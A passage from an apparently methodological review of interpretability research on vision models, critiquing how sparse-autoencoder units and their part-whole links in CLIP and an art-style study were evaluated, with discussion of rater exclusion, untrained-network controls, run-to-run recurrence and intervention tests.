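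None of these tests depends on the links between units. Two other scores are better evidence of whether the units represent parts, because they measure the overlap between active units and hand-drawn outlines of parts. The overlap was 44.3 per cent when the researchers chose the best unit separately for each image. It fell to 15.3 per cent when they had to use the same unit for a part in every image, and this score ignores images in which the unit is inactive. So a wheel usually activates some unit that roughly fits it, but Insight has few units that reliably outline one kind of part. Even random units would score above zero if the researchers chose the best of thousands for each image.

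The researchers also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate the units and links, with five people per question. The workers rated more than half of the units as mostly or completely consistent, and most of the 990 linked pairs as mostly or fully related.

For comparison, the researchers included 110 random pairs, but they excluded every rater who scored any of these pairs above 3 out of 5. This removes careless raters, but it also guarantees low scores for the random pairs and so exaggerates their contrast with the linked pairs. Random pairs are easy to tell from linked ones anyway. A harder test would use pairs that often appear together but fall just short of the 0.75 threshold.

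People rated only how closely the two units were related. To check the direction, the researchers asked GPT-5.5 which unit was the parent. Its answer matched Insight's for 79.8 per cent of the pairs whose units were consistent and related. Guessing would give 50 per cent if GPT-5.5 had to choose between two directions. Neither test checked whether the child was a part or a kind of the parent.

### Artistic style as a combination of patches

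A hierarchy can also connect whole images with typical details. In *Does AI See like Art Historians?*, Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to identify the style of artworks, such as Baroque or Romanticism. They recorded each model's internal vector as it began to name the style, both for whole images and for each of 16 patches shown separately. They then used semi-nonnegative matrix factorization to express each vector as a sum of a few components, much as a sparse autoencoder does. For Qwen3 and one set of paintings, this gave 32 image concepts and 128 patch concepts.

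The researchers linked the two levels by PMI. Dense crosshatching, for example, would be characteristic of an image concept if it occurred in 60 per cent of the images with that concept but in 15 per cent of all images. Unlike Insight's rule, PMI accounts for how common each concept is. But its value is the same in both directions, and the two levels exist only because the researchers cut the images into patches.

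To explain a new painting, the method finds the painting's strongest image concept and lists the patch concepts with the highest PMI, without checking whether they appear in the painting. For example, the third patch concept it listed for *The Temptation of St. Anthony* by David Teniers II was absent from the picture.

Six art historians on the research team evaluated the results. Of the 128 patch concepts, they rated 93 as at least moderately coherent. They then judged concepts for 50 artworks without knowing which ones the method had selected and which were random. They found that 17 per cent of the selected concepts were not visible in the artwork, compared with 70 per cent of the random ones. They considered 71 per cent of the selected concepts relevant to the model's choice of style and 67 per cent relevant to their own, while they dismissed over 90 per cent of the random concepts as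 irrelevant. (The paper's conclusion gives the share of relevant concepts as 73 per cent, which matches neither figure.)

The disagreements suggest that the model relies more on subject matter than art historians do. For example, it strongly associated trees and forests with Romanticism, but the historians did not make that connection from the concept alone.

### Untrained networks and repeated runs

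A sparse autoencoder finds units in any collection of features, so an untrained network is an important control. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and automated tests rated their units about as interpretable as those from trained models. Wittenmayer and colleagues do not report such a control for CLIP. A Matryoshka autoencoder might well extract a broad "dark" unit and a narrower "dark with stripes" unit even from an untrained encoder, and the 0.75 rule would link them.

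The units may also change when researchers repeat the training. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of a language model from different random starts and found that only about 30 per cent of the units recurred. Links are less likely to recur than units because both ends have to reappear. If each end did so independently 30 per cent of the time, only 9 per cent of the links would recur.

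Wittenmayer and colleagues compared vocabularies of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 units, whose average scores for labelling image regions were 41.1, 41.3 and 40.8. Vocabularies with similar scores can still contain different units, as *CAPTOR*'s repeated clusterings showed. Wittenmayer and colleagues do not report how many links recur between runs. Applying the whole procedure to data from the random hierarchy model would also help, because the correct parent of every symbol is known.

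### Changing a unit

Interventions show whether a unit affects a network's output. Wittenmayer and colleagues trained a language model to write captions from Insight's reconstructed features. When they set a "zebra" unit to zero, the zebra disappeared from the caption. For another image, they could remove the cake from the caption while keeping the drink. These are selected examples, and the researchers didn't compare them with changes to random units. They show that the language model uses the units, but not that CLIP does, because CLIP had already computed its features before the researchers changed anything.

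Limpijankit and colleagues blurred the four patches with the concepts most strongly tied to the style the model predicted. The model's confidence in that style fell further than when they blurred four random patches, and the difference was statistically significant in almost every case. However, the chosen patches may simply contain more detail. In one painting they showed a ship, water and birds, and blurring those probably removes more information than blurring empty sky.

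They also subtracted individual concepts from the model's internal vector for a patch and compared the effect with that of ten random directions of equal size. The more strongly a concept predicted a style, the more removing it reduced the model's confidence in that style (a rank correlation of −0.71). This is good evidence that the model uses the patch concepts, but the experiment doesn't test their links with the image concepts.

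To test a link between a part and a whole, researchers would have to change the part and observe the whole. They can't do this within Insight's list of units, because the autoencoder computes the wheel and car units side by side from the same patch feature, so switching one off leaves the other unchanged. They would need to extract units from two layers of CLIP, remove "wheel" from the earlier layer, and compare how far "car" falls in the later layer with how far it falls when a random unit of equal strength is removed. Kowal and colleagues come closest by calculating links between layers, but when they suppressed concepts, they measured only the final classification accuracy.
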